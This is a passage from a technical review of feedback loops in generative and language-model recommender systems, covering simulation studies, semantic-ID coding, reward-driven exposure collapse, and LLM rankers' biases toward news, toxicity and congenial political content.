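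For the viewer who watched ten films, the experiment compares a history that gains ten recommendations with one that gains five recommendations and five real choices, so both numbers change at once. A third run could add only the five real choices. If recall also rose by about 24% in that run, the recommendations would have had little effect; if it rose much more, they would have been lowering recall. A run with α = 0, adding all ten real choices, would show how much recall changes over the five periods without any feedback loop.

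That last comparison matters because some periods are harder to predict than others. The periods cover equal lengths of time, so the number of active people and the number of items to predict can differ between them.

In EchoTrace, changing α reversed the trend in accuracy, whereas in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, following recommendations more often changed the level of variety but not its trend. The two results are compatible, partly because they measure different outcomes and partly because only EchoTrace takes its unaided choices from the log, so those choices add new information about real people.

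Generative models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the rare parts of the original data, a process called model collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. EchoTrace always keeps the original log, which may be one reason recall fell only modestly at α = 1.

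However, keeping real data may not be enough. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a loop that mixes real and synthetic data is safe only if the synthetic share in each round stays below a limit that depends on the task. EchoTrace tested only two values of α, so its results don't establish whether recommenders have such a limit or where it lies. An α of 0.5 is also not a safe level that a platform could adopt. A platform has no simple way to set α because it cannot easily tell which choices people would have made without its recommendations.

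### Newer models and similar loops

Park and colleagues repeated the content-generation tests with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B. Both invented occupations outside the MovieLens list, such as "blue-collar worker" and "film enthusiast", and Claude Haiku 4.5 inferred a much more unbalanced mix of men and women than Qwen3-14B did. The finding that language models write unreliable profiles is therefore not specific to GPT-4o.

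EchoTrace keeps OPT-6.7B as the language model in A-LLMRec. OPT-6.7B dates from 2022 and is far weaker than current models, so the rates of invented titles in particular may not apply to newer recommenders. The results on group distance and attention also come from this one system. EchoTrace gives no evidence on whether a stronger model would rely less on the last few items in a history or follow them more closely because it interprets them better.

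Nobody appears to have replicated EchoTrace yet, although its code is public. The most similar studies build the feedback loop differently. *Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou et al., 2024) simulated a catalogue that gradually fills with text written by language models. The recommenders ranked this text further above human writing as they retrained on simulated clicks. This is more direct evidence of self-reinforcing exposure than a distance between vectors, because ranking determines what people see. However, the language model in this simulation writes the items rather than choosing among them.

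*Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* (2024) reports a more favourable result. It pairs a language model that recommends with another that plays the user, and lets them respond to each other over several rounds. Recommendations were 11.5% better on average than those of the recommending model alone, and popularity and position bias did not worsen. The simulated user's responses give the recommender a chance to correct itself about what the user wants, whereas in EchoTrace every recommendation counts as a success.

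The simulation by Yang and colleagues is better designed to separate the effect of a generative recommender from the effect of the feedback loop, because it runs generative and conventional recommenders under the same conditions.

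## Simulations and training tests of generative recommenders

Yang and colleagues tested two generative and two conventional recommenders in the same simulated feedback loop, called RecLoop. The generative recommenders mostly kept individual users' lists more varied than the conventional ones did, but on one of the two datasets they concentrated exposure on fewer items. A language model simulated the users, and it is unclear how well simulated users predict what real people would choose. In a separate experiment, some training methods concentrated a generative recommender's output before any user had responded to it.

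### How an item becomes a code

To give an item a code, engineers usually start by turning its title and description into an embedding. They then approximate the embedding in steps, a method known as residual quantisation. Each step has its own codebook, a numbered set of reference vectors. The system finds the vector in the first codebook that is closest to the embedding, and that vector's number becomes the item's first code. It subtracts this vector from the embedding and looks up what remains in the second codebook:

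remainder at step 1 = the item's embedding

code at step d = number of the closest vector in codebook d

remainder at step d + 1 = remainder at step d − that closest vector

Suppose an espresso machine has the embedding (9, 4), and the closest vector in the first codebook is number 12, (8, 2). This leaves a remainder of (1, 2). Suppose the vector closest to that remainder in the second codebook is number 7, (1, 1), which leaves (0, 1), and vector 31 in the third codebook matches this exactly. The machine's code is then 12-7-31.

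*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) used this method in TIGER, one of the recommenders in RecLoop. Because similar items share their opening codes, the model can apply what it learns about one item to others like it, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains. A few small codebooks can also cover a huge catalogue. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (2026) uses codes trained on Facebook Feed data, with three or four codebooks of 2,048 vectors each, and three such codebooks allow about 8.6 billion combinations.

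A generative recommender predicts the codes in order, so the probability of an item is a product:

P(item) = P(code 1) × P(code 2, given code 1) × P(code 3, given codes 1 and 2)

No item can be more probable than its first code. If retraining halves the probability of code 12, the first code of every kitchen product, all of those products become half as likely, including espresso machines, even if no user has ever scrolled past one.

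The search for the best items can make early codes matter even more. Many systems use beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step. Suppose a search keeps two, and the first codes 40, 55 and 12 have probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The search drops 12. If the espresso machine has nine tenths of the probability under 12, its overall probability is 0.27. That could be the highest of any item in the catalogue, but the user will not see the machine.

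Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Echoes in Filter Bubble* that whenever the codes of a popular and an obscure item diverge, the model favours the popular branch by more than the data justify. If it does so by a factor of 1.5 each time, an obscure item whose code diverges from those of popular items at three points is disadvantaged by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

Their proof that ordinary training causes this bias is incomplete. It includes the many training examples that make an obscure item's codes less probable, but leaves out the few in which that item is the right answer. Each of those few makes the codes more probable by a much larger amount, and the two effects cancel out in a model that fits its data perfectly.

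Yin and colleagues found that in three generative recommenders, the most popular fifth of items filled more than 97% of the places on users' lists. One of the three, LC-Rec, recommended popular items 24,212 times and all others 560 times. Yin and colleagues then built a recommender that assigns codes to popular items first. Each less popular item gets the code of the most similar popular item, followed by extra numbers, so the two compete at only one step. Together with a change to the training objective, this raised the share of recommendations that went to less popular items from 2% to 38%. The hit rate was on average about 7% lower than LC-Rec's.

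### How RecLoop works

RecLoop starts from Amazon reviews of office products (4,905 users and 2,420 items) and of toys and games (19,412 users and 11,924 items). For each user, the language model Qwen3-8B writes a profile of tastes and shopping habits based on real purchases and reviews. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender shows the user five items, and Qwen3-8B picks one after reading the profile, the user's choices from the last five cycles and the items' descriptions. RecLoop then adds the choice to the user's history and retrains the recommender. Every five cycles, Qwen3-8B revises the profile to reflect the choices so far.

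Two of the recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, are conventional sequential models that score every item. TIGER and OneRec generate codes, and OneRec is built on a large language model. Yang and colleagues trained OneRec only to predict users' next choices, without reinforcement learning, so that its training would resemble that of the conventional models.

Users began with short histories, averaging about 11 purchases for office products and nine for toys. If every user chose an item in every cycle, Qwen3-8B's simulated choices made up about 56% of the office training data and 62% of the toy data by the last cycle. The last set of recommendations would then have depended more, on average, on those choices than on real shoppers' purchases. RecLoop has no run in which a recommender stops retraining, so its results cannot separate the effect of retraining from that of the growing histories.

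### Results by measure

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are "generally less prone" to information cocoons, but this is true of only some measures. The table shows values from the last cycle.

| Measure | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between users, office products | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Overlap between users, toys | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
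| Gini coefficient, toys | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

The evidence for the claim is strongest on narrowing. Category entropy fell in nearly every case, fastest under SASRec and Mamba4Rec. Under OneRec it went up and down, and for the finest-grained toy categories it stayed about 50% above its starting value. However, Yang and colleagues plot entropy relative to each model's own first cycle, so a model whose lists were narrow from the start could look better than one whose lists began broad and narrowed somewhat.

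The results on homogenisation differed between the two datasets. Two lists of five items have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two. With office products, two users of SASRec therefore had nearly two items in common on average, while two users of OneRec usually had one or none. With toys, TIGER had the lowest overlap and OneRec the highest. OneRec's overlap rose from about 0.048 to 0.103 by the fourth cycle, then fell. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once. The large gap between SASRec and OneRec on office products would probably appear again in a rerun, but the small one on toys might not.

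Coverage is also mixed. OneRec kept more of the office catalogue in circulation than any other model, but less of the toy catalogue.

Concentration is where the claim fails most clearly. The Gini coefficient generally rose under all four models. By the end it was between 0.966 and 0.993 for office products, with OneRec lowest and SASRec highest, but for toys both generative models ended above both conventional ones. For the 11,924 toys, the last column converts each coefficient into the number of equally exposed items that would produce it:

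| Model | Gini, first cycle | Gini, last cycle | Equivalent number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.598 | 0.907 | 4,793 → 1,109 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.569 | 0.760 | 5,139 → 2,862 |
| TIGER | 0.933 | 0.970 | 799 → 358 |
| OneRec | 0.903 | 0.916 | 1,157 → 1,002 |

Most of the generative models' concentration was already present in the first cycle, before any simulated user had made a choice, so it must come from their initial training or from how they generate lists. TIGER's coefficient rose by only 0.037, but its equivalent number of items more than halved, a larger proportional loss than Mamba4Rec's. OneRec was the only model that the loop barely changed.

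*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* gives similar evidence about the starting point. When SASRec ranked Amazon beauty products for 15,750 users, 3,407 different items ranked first for at least one user. A language model trained to generate codes from the same users' histories ranked only 1,317 different items first, although it predicted the users' next choices more accurately.

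### Narrowing inside the codes

Yang and colleagues also measured code entropy, which is calculated like category entropy but uses the codes at one position instead of categories. The table shows how far it fell over 15 cycles for office products.

| Position in the code | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|
| First | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Second | 40.4% | 18.9% |
| Third | 13.4% | 13.4% |

The ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0% of all items TIGER recommended in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. Feedback had moved most recommendations into a few broad regions of the catalogue. OneRec changed less, and its ten most common first codes reached 43.3% for toys.

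Yang and colleagues suggest that the later codes preserve variety and so slow the formation of cocoons. But part of the pattern arises because the five items on a list must be different, so if they share their early codes, they have to differ in later ones. A list running from 12-7-1 to 12-7-5 has zero entropy at the first two positions and the highest possible entropy at the third, even though all five items might be espresso machines.

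With office products, TIGER rarely recommended the same items to different users, so overlap was low. But the items' first codes were concentrated, so most of the items came from the same few regions. Overlap does not detect this form of homogenisation.

Yang and colleagues measure this kind of narrowing by looking up the codes of the items on each list. They say it cannot be measured for conventional recommenders, which do not generate codes, but researchers could look up the same codes for SASRec's lists to see whether its recommendations also drift into a few regions. Without that comparison, the results do not establish that this narrowing is specific to generative models.

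### Code construction and model size

Yang and colleagues compared codes built from text with codes built from behaviour, keeping the rest of the coding method the same. Text-based codes group items with similar descriptions. Behaviour-based codes start from the embeddings of a trained recommender, in this case SASRec, so they group items that the same people buy.

With office products, TIGER's output collapsed further under behaviour-based codes than under text-based ones, and by the last cycles it was generating far fewer distinct codes at the finest level. This is probably because of popularity bias, since popular items often end up close together in behavioural embeddings. The type of code hardly affected OneRec with office products, but with toys, OneRec's entropy at the finer levels fell less under behaviour-based codes. The choice of code therefore matters, but neither type is safer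 in general.

Larger versions of OneRec used more of the available codes. The last cycle with toys gave these results for the smallest and largest versions, which have 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters:

| Position in the code | Codes in use, 0.5B | Codes in use, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63 of 256 | 129 of 256 |
| Second | 119 of 256 | 241 of 256 |
| Third | 70 of 256 | 233 of 256 |

The reported code entropies also rise with model size, to between 6.7 and 7.2 for the largest model. The entropy of five items cannot exceed 2.32 bits, so these figures cannot be averages over individual lists and presumably describe all users' lists combined. If so, they are evidence that larger models spread exposure across more of the catalogue, but not that any one person's list stayed broader. The largest model had the highest entropy throughout the run, so some of its final advantage may have been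 there at the start. Size made less difference with office products.

Yin and colleagues report that popularity bias persisted as LC-Rec grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, but their results show that it weakened, with the average popularity of recommended items falling by about a third. The largest version still rarely predicted a user's next choice correctly when that choice was a less popular item. Together, the two studies suggest that increasing model size reduces concentration without removing it, at least among models that are small by current standards.

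### Can a language model stand in for a shopper?

Yang and colleagues did not check Qwen3-8B's choices against real behaviour on their datasets. They therefore regard the results as a controlled comparison between recommenders and advise against using the size of the effects to estimate what would happen on a real platform. But the comparison is fair only if the simulated users' errors affect all four recommenders about equally. Qwen3-8B judges items by their text, and in the main comparison the generative models' codes also come from text. A real shopper who reacts to a photograph or buys whatever a friend bought might respond differently to those models' recommendations.

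Simulated users are probably too willing to choose an item. RecLoop's prompt tells the model to select exactly one item, although a later line allows it to select none. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested whether simulated customers lose interest when real ones do. The data were 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages.

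The simulated buyers behaved much like real ones, but the simulated non-buyers were too keen. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Real non-buyers were weighing up the purchase in 21.9% of messages, compared with 40.1% for simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making simulated buyers too reluctant. A sales chat is different from a list of five products, so these figures may not carry over. But if RecLoop's simulated users are also too keen, the log will record a success each time a real person would have ignored the whole list.

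Simulated users may also have narrower tastes than the people they represent. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had 348 people choose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 items each, and compared the 12,097 choices with those of language-model agents. An agent given no information about a person picked more popular items than the person did, but from a wider range. An agent given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked less popular items than the person did. Its choices covered genres about as evenly as the person's but were more similar to one another in content.

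Agents chose more popular and less varied items when they picked one item at a time, and when they worked from a person's choices in the same field instead of a general summary. RecLoop does both, so some of the narrowing under all four recommenders could come from the simulated shoppers. But agents that knew a person's choices in the same field better reflected which people had unusual or varied tastes, particularly when they picked all their items at once.

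Several smaller findings point to other distortions. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long simulated users browse also affected what they liked. According to *SimUSER* (2025), an earlier simulator made larger errors when rating niche items outside its language model's knowledge. RecLoop reduces this risk by including a description of each item in the prompt. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that popularity strongly influenced the agents' behaviour and that their personal preferences were weaker than those of human users. However, those agents were not imitating particular people, and the personalised agents in the study by Matz and colleagues tended away from popular items.

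The best evidence for simulated users comes from models trained on human behaviour. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, used the same language model as RecLoop, Qwen3-8B, but trained it to explain real users' choices. They also gave each simulated user a daily schedule with times, places and needs. When a person had chosen half the films in a set, the simulated user correctly classified about 82% of the films as chosen or not chosen.

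Bougie and colleagues also compared their simulator's predictions with the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. The predictions correlated with the real results more closely than those of earlier simulators. They then deployed a recommender with settings chosen using the simulator. Its average viewing ratio was 0.589, compared with 0.535 for settings chosen using NDCG, a standard accuracy score, and 0.521 for the original settings.

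Training on human data seems to make models much better at predicting what shoppers do. *AlignUSER* (2026) tested whether models could predict a real shopper's exact next action on a website, including the button clicked or the words typed. General-purpose models that relied on a prompt were right 8 to 22% of the time, while models trained on human shopping sessions were right 51 to 53% of the time. RecLoop's simulated shoppers also rely on a prompt, but they have the easier task of choosing among five items.

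Even the trained simulators have not been shown to narrow their choices at the same rate as real people, which is what matters most for RecLoop. The 55 experiments measured how many pages people visited. A simulator could predict that correctly while choosing from too few categories, which would make every recommender look worse at preserving variety. *AlignUSER* also covers only sessions of a few dozen steps, and warns that news reading or social media feeds may need longer memory and explicit long-term goals. To validate RecLoop's users, researchers would need to show real and simulated people the same lists over many cycles and compare how quickly their choices narrow.

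### When training rewards the same items for everyone

RecLoop leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, from November 2026, tested what happens when the reward comes from a conventional recommender, in this case SASRec, which does not change during training. A small language model generates 16 items for a user, SASRec scores them, and training makes items with above-average scores more probable.

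The study used Amazon data on beauty products and sports goods, and wrote items either as codes or as one dedicated token each. In all four combinations, training on SASRec's scores caused exposure collapse, with the number of different items in first place falling by 36 to 80%. SASRec gives different people different recommendations when it ranks items directly, so the trained model was much less personalised than the scorer it learned from.

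To explain this, the study splits each score into two parts:

score(user, item) = the item's average score across users + this user's difference from that average

Suppose SASRec gives two users these scores:

| | Phone charger | Chess set | Watercolours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If SASRec ranks the items directly, Ana gets the chess set and Ben gets the watercolours. But during training, the charger scores above average for both users, so every update that includes it pushes the model towards recommending it. Ana's updates push the model towards the chess set, while Ben's push it away. Until the model has learned to tell the two users apart, the charger is its safest choice. The study subtracts each item's average reward, a step it calls centring, which changes the charger's reward to 0 for both users. The chess set's reward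 becomes +3.5 for Ana and −3.5 for Ben, so the model can increase its reward only by learning each user's preferences.

The example illustrates a plausible mechanism, and the study tested the role of the shared part, the item averages, more directly by training on each part of the score alone. With beauty products written as codes, 837 different items ranked first after training on the full score, compared with 32 after training on the averages alone and 1,830 after training on the differences alone. Doubling the weight of the averages reduced the number from 837 to 358. Random rewards had almost no effect, so further training alone does not explain the collapse. The study describes the averages as one contributor to the collapse but does not estimate how much they contributed.

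After centring, some items can still earn the largest rewards because their scores vary much more between users. The study therefore also tested standardisation, which divides each centred score by the typical spread of that item's scores. The table shows how many different items came first.

| Dataset and item format | Before reward training | Full score | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
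| Beauty, codes | 1,317 | 837 | 1,830 | 1,915 |
| Beauty, single tokens | 857 | 544 | 829 | 874 |
| Sports, codes | 840 | 169 | 699 | 1,652 |
| Sports, single tokens | 463 | 168 | 266 | 366 |

Centring alone produced 1.5 to 4.1 times as many different first items as the full score. The study's largest gain, 9.8 times, came from standardisation on sports goods written as codes. That figure is high partly because the collapse there was severe. Compared with the model before reward training, standardisation roughly doubled the number of items. With sports goods written as single tokens, neither correction fully reversed the collapse.

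Accuracy stayed similar overall. When items were written as codes, the share of users whose next item was in the top ten rose from 4.2% with the full score to 4.6% with standardised scores for sports goods, and fell from 8.4% to 8.2% for beauty products. When items were written as single tokens, both corrections slightly improved accuracy.

The effect was larger among users with less common tastes than among users overall. For users whose next choice was of middling popularity, training on the full score reduced the hit rate by 9 to 56%. Standardisation raised it to between 1.3 and 2.8 times the level under the full score. With beauty products, standardisation also somewhat lowered the hit rate for users whose next choice was popular.

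Penalising popular items helped less than either correction. An item's average score is related to its popularity but not identical to it, so a penalty based on purchase counts misses some of the items that SASRec favours for everyone. Correcting only the 1% of items with the highest averages achieved 27 to 44% of the gain from centring all items, which suggests that a few items cause much of the problem.

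The results held with four different scoring models and, in one setting, with two other language models, but all the language models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The danger also depends on the reward, since one based mainly on whether the model generated the user's actual next item did not cause collapse in any of the four combinations. Two existing systems, MiniOneRec and ReRe, lost accuracy when trained with rewards like SASRec's scores, and their final versions use other rewards.

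No users responded to the recommendations in this experiment. On a live platform, people would choose from the concentrated lists, and the company might retrain the scoring model on those choices. The favoured items' average scores would then probably rise, and the next round of training would push the recommender even more strongly towards recommending them to everyone. Combining reward training with a closed-loop simulation would test this.

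## Controlled tests of language models as rankers of posts and videos

In a closed-loop simulation, it can be hard to separate the ranker's own tendencies from the effects of simulated users' responses. Two experiments from 2026 isolate the ranker. They give several language models the same real posts or videos, vary the model or its instructions, and compare the top-ranked items with the full set. Nobody sees the resulting lists and no model retrains on them, so the experiments can show which material a language model favours, but not whether exposure to it reinforces itself.

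### Choosing ten posts from a hundred

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers sampled 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, a model received 100 of these posts and returned the ten it ranked highest. The three models, three platforms and six prompts made 54 conditions, with 100 trials each. The models therefore selected 54,000 posts in total, not the 540,000 the paper reports, which is the number of posts they chose from.

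The models received only the first 200 characters of each post and no information about its author, its likes or the person who would read it, so every reader would get the same ten posts. A platform that ranked this way would make feeds more alike, whatever kind of post the model ranked highest. The experiment therefore cannot show polarised exposure, despite the paper's title.

Five of the six prompts gave an objective, which was to find posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get the most engagement, inform people, or provoke debate. The sixth, the "neutral" prompt, gave only an instruction to rank the posts. But all six ended with the same instruction to rank them "from most to least relevant", without specifying a reader or a subject, so even under the neutral prompt the model had to apply some standard of relevance.

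To measure bias, the team scored every post on features such as toxicity and compared averages:

Directional bias = (average score of selected posts) − (average score of all posts in the pool)

If the pool averages 0.45 and the selected posts average 0.65, the bias is +0.20. For categories such as topic, the bias is the difference between a category's share of the selected posts and its share of the pool.

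Polarisation, scored from 0 to 1, showed the strongest bias of the 13 features. Averaged over models and platforms, selected posts scored 0.231 higher than the pool under the debate prompt and 0.208 higher under the neutral prompt. The gap was smaller under the engagement prompt (0.157) and the informative prompt (0.149). The three models had nearly the same average bias, between +0.127 and +0.134.

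The paper's abstract describes this bias as present in all configurations, which is too strong, because the average bias on X under the general-audience prompt was −0.002. The bias looks weaker on Bluesky (+0.095) and Reddit (+0.103) than on X (+0.199), but this may only be because the Bluesky and Reddit pools already averaged about 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so the selected posts could score at most about 0.2 higher.

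### Polarised posts, or posts about the news?

Pagan and colleagues' polarisation score may not measure polarisation. They used one language classifier for both polarisation and topic, and they cite *Twitter Topic Classification* (2022) as its source. In that paper, Antypas, Ushio and colleagues trained classifiers on 11,267 tweets that people had sorted into 19 topics, such as sports, family, and "news & social concern", but polarisation was not one of the topics.

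The average polarisation scores of the three pools were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82. The shares of posts about news and social concern were 44.6%, 77.5% and 82.3%. The two measures also moved together when the prompt changed. The last column of the table averages the paper's results for the three platforms.

| Prompt | Rise in polarisation score | Rise in share of news posts |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke debate | +0.231 | +0.246 |
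| Neutral | +0.208 | +0.221 |
| Most engagement | +0.157 | +0.173 |
| Informative | +0.149 | +0.129 |
| General audience and viral, averaged | about +0.02 | about +0.01 |

The simplest explanation is that the score mostly reflects how likely a post is to be about news or social issues. A calm report on interest rates could then score as high as an attack on the opposing party. This would explain why a prompt asking for informative posts appears to favour polarised ones. Comparing hostile and calm posts within the news category would show whether the models favour hostility as well as news.

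The finding would still matter if it showed only a preference for news, though a change in subject is less concerning than a preference for divisive posts. Under the neutral prompt on X, the share of news posts rose by 35 percentage points, and the share of posts about people's daily lives fell by 24. A platform that added such a ranker without a stated objective would turn a mixed feed into one made up largely of current affairs.

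### What an R-squared of 0.055 means

The study also reports R², the share of variation in a feature that is associated with selection. R² is 0.055 for polarisation and lower for every other feature, which makes the biases look trivial.

The team calculated R² from Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores:

R² = d² / (d² + 4)

An R² of 0.055 corresponds to a d of about 0.48. If half the posts in a pool were about politics, this would mean that about 74% of the selected posts are about politics, instead of 50%. Even if every selected post were about politics, the formula would give an R² of only about 0.22. The average bias is therefore large enough for a reader to notice.

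The bias in the polarisation score was significant in 98% of conditions, but statistical significance is less informative here because each condition draws 10,000 posts from the same 5,000, so many posts appear several times. The random seeds also produced the same sets of posts for every model and prompt, which makes comparisons between models fairer but means that agreement across conditions does not show that the result would hold for other posts.

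### Toxicity depends on the instruction

The prompt had a much clearer effect on toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity averaged about 0.13 in the pools. Among selected posts, it averaged about 0.22 with the engagement prompt and about 0.04 with the informative prompt. The effects of all six prompts nearly cancelled out, so the average bias was +0.002.

| Model | Toxicity bias, engagement prompt | Toxicity bias, informative prompt |
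|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.028 | −0.055 |

The models had no engagement data, so they must have learned in training to associate mildly toxic posts with likes and comments. An engineer who asked any of the three models for engagement would get more toxic posts without asking for them.

Similar-sounding prompts also had different effects. Asking for posts that would get likes, shares and comments produced the most negative selections of any prompt, while asking for posts that would go viral produced more positive selections.

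### Left-leaning authors

Pagan and colleagues also estimated the politics of each author on X by having two smaller language models read the author's profile and posts. They kept a label only if both models agreed. By these labels, right-leaning authors had written 43.4% of the posts in the pool and left-leaning authors 17.9%. Most of the rest came from authors whose politics the models could not determine.

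On average, left-leaning authors' share of posts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the selection than in the pool, and right-leaning authors' share was 4.2 points lower. A post therefore had about a 15% chance of selection if its author was left-leaning and about a 9% chance if its author was right-leaning, compared with 10% overall. Right-leaning authors still wrote more of the selected posts on average, about 39% compared with about 27% for left-leaning authors, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the selections "systematically invert" the pool's political composition.

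The prompt made a large difference. The left-leaning share rose by 16.7 points under the debate prompt and 14.4 under the neutral one, but hardly changed under the viral prompt. Right-leaning authors' share fell most under the informative prompt, by 12.4 points, and rose by 3.6 points under the engagement prompt.

One possible cause is the models' training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the datasets it examined, and the skew correlated with the views that models expressed. But the paper studied other models, and a model that expresses left-leaning views does not necessarily select left-leaning posts.

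Subject matter is another possible cause. If the left-leaning authors in this sample posted more about the news, a preference for news would favour them whatever their politics. The results fit this explanation only partly. The advantage of left-leaning authors was largest under the two prompts that most favoured news, and it disappeared under the viral prompt, which did not favour news on X. But the general-audience prompt did not favour news on X either, and right-leaning authors still lost 10.5 points under it. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning authors within the same topic would help separate the two causes.

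The sample is also small. The team classified only 279 authors and could assign a political leaning to about 177 of them. A few prolific or unusually readable accounts could explain much of the difference, which would then appear with every model and prompt because they all ranked posts by the same authors. The result is good evidence about this collection of posts but weak evidence about X as a whole.

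### Reranking YouTube's sidebar

Ghasemian and colleagues tested personalised ranking, which can produce polarised exposure. They used YouTube histories that the media-measurement company Nielsen recorded from US adults in 2021 and 2022. Because Nielsen did not record what YouTube recommended to these people, an earlier project had replayed the histories through automated accounts and saved the top 30 sidebar recommendations after each video.

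A session in this study consists of ten videos that a person watched in a row and the 30 recommendations that followed. The team kept sessions with enough political or social content, which left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. Many sessions overlap because each starts one video after the previous one. To account for this, the team calculated confidence intervals by resampling people rather than sessions.

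Every ranker in the experiment ordered the same 30 videos. The team compared four approaches:

- YouTube's own order.
- An embedding reranker, which sorts the candidates by how close their text embeddings are to those of the recent history. It takes no instructions.
- A language model with a plain prompt, which asks it to rank videos by how well they fit the person's history.
- A language model with a constrained prompt, which adds instructions to include diverse viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial and extremist videos.

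The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights are public. For each video, they received a summary of up to 150 words based on roughly the first ten minutes.

The main measure is the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = probability that a target video ranks above a non-target video

An AUC of 0.5 means the ranker favours neither targets nor non-targets, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every target above every non-target. A list of four videos with targets in first and third place has four pairs of a target and a non-target. The target ranks higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

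The targets for congenial AUC are videos that share the political lean of the person's history. The targets for problematic AUC are videos labelled conspiratorial or extremist. Topic AUC and next-video AUC measure relevance. The targets for topic AUC are videos on the main topics of the history, and the target for next-video AUC is the candidate most similar to what the person watched next.

The main results cover only the 5,965 right-leaning sessions, which came from 76 people. There were 1,703 left-leaning sessions, and those furthest to the left came from only nine people. Left-leaning problematic videos were also rare in the data.

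| Ranker | Next video | Topic | Congenial | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embeddings | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.8, plain | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, constrained | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, constrained | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
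| Qwen3.8, constrained | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

### Closer to the history, and narrower

With the plain prompt, all three language models ranked videos closer to people's interests than YouTube did, and they also moved videos that matched people's politics up the list. The range of political positions in the top ten narrowed moderately. Its entropy, over five positions from far left to far right, fell from 1.51 bits under YouTube's order to between 1.31 and 1.35, which is roughly like going from 2.8 equally common positions to 2.5.

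The embedding reranker narrowed the list slightly more, to 1.29 bits, and had a higher congenial AUC than two of the three language models. The narrowing is therefore not limited to language models that follow prompts. Right-leaning videos share certain words and arguments, so any method that looks for similar text will tend to find more of them for people who already watch them.

AUC measures only how the 30 videos were ordered, not how YouTube chose them, so YouTube's congenial AUC of 0.50 doesn't mean that its recommendations were politically balanced. If 25 of the 30 leaned right and their order was random, the AUC would still be 0.5. Audits of YouTube's own recommendations are better evidence of how it chooses videos, but their results have been mixed.

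With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also ranked problematic videos higher than YouTube did. The share of these videos in the top five places, with higher places counting more, was 20% in YouTube's order and 35% with each model. These shares are probably too high, because the labelling model wrongly flagged many videos as problematic. The comparison between rankers is more reliable, since all of them ranked the same labelled videos.

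Some of this rise may follow from the rise in congenial videos. Most of the problematic videos leaned right, so a ranker that promotes right-leaning videos in right-leaning sessions will tend to promote problematic ones too. But a ranker can promote congenial videos without promoting problematic ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, with a congenial AUC of 0.64 and a problematic AUC of 0.50.

Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol may have built-in restrictions on partisan material. When they explicitly told it to match viewers' politics, it declined 590 of 600 requests. Greater capability alone does not explain the difference, because Qwen3.8 is also a recent model and did promote problematic videos.

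GPT-5.6 Sol behaved more like the other two models on another measure. The team fitted a line relating the share of problematic videos in each watch history to their share in the recommendations. The line was steeper than YouTube's under all three language models, by 0.049 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.052 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.077 for Qwen3.8, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. So although GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly promote problematic videos overall, it matched them more closely than YouTube did to people who already watched them. The effect is small. If the slope is 0.05 steeper, moving from a history with no problematic videos to one with only problematic videos raises their share of recommendations by five percentage points more than under YouTube's order.

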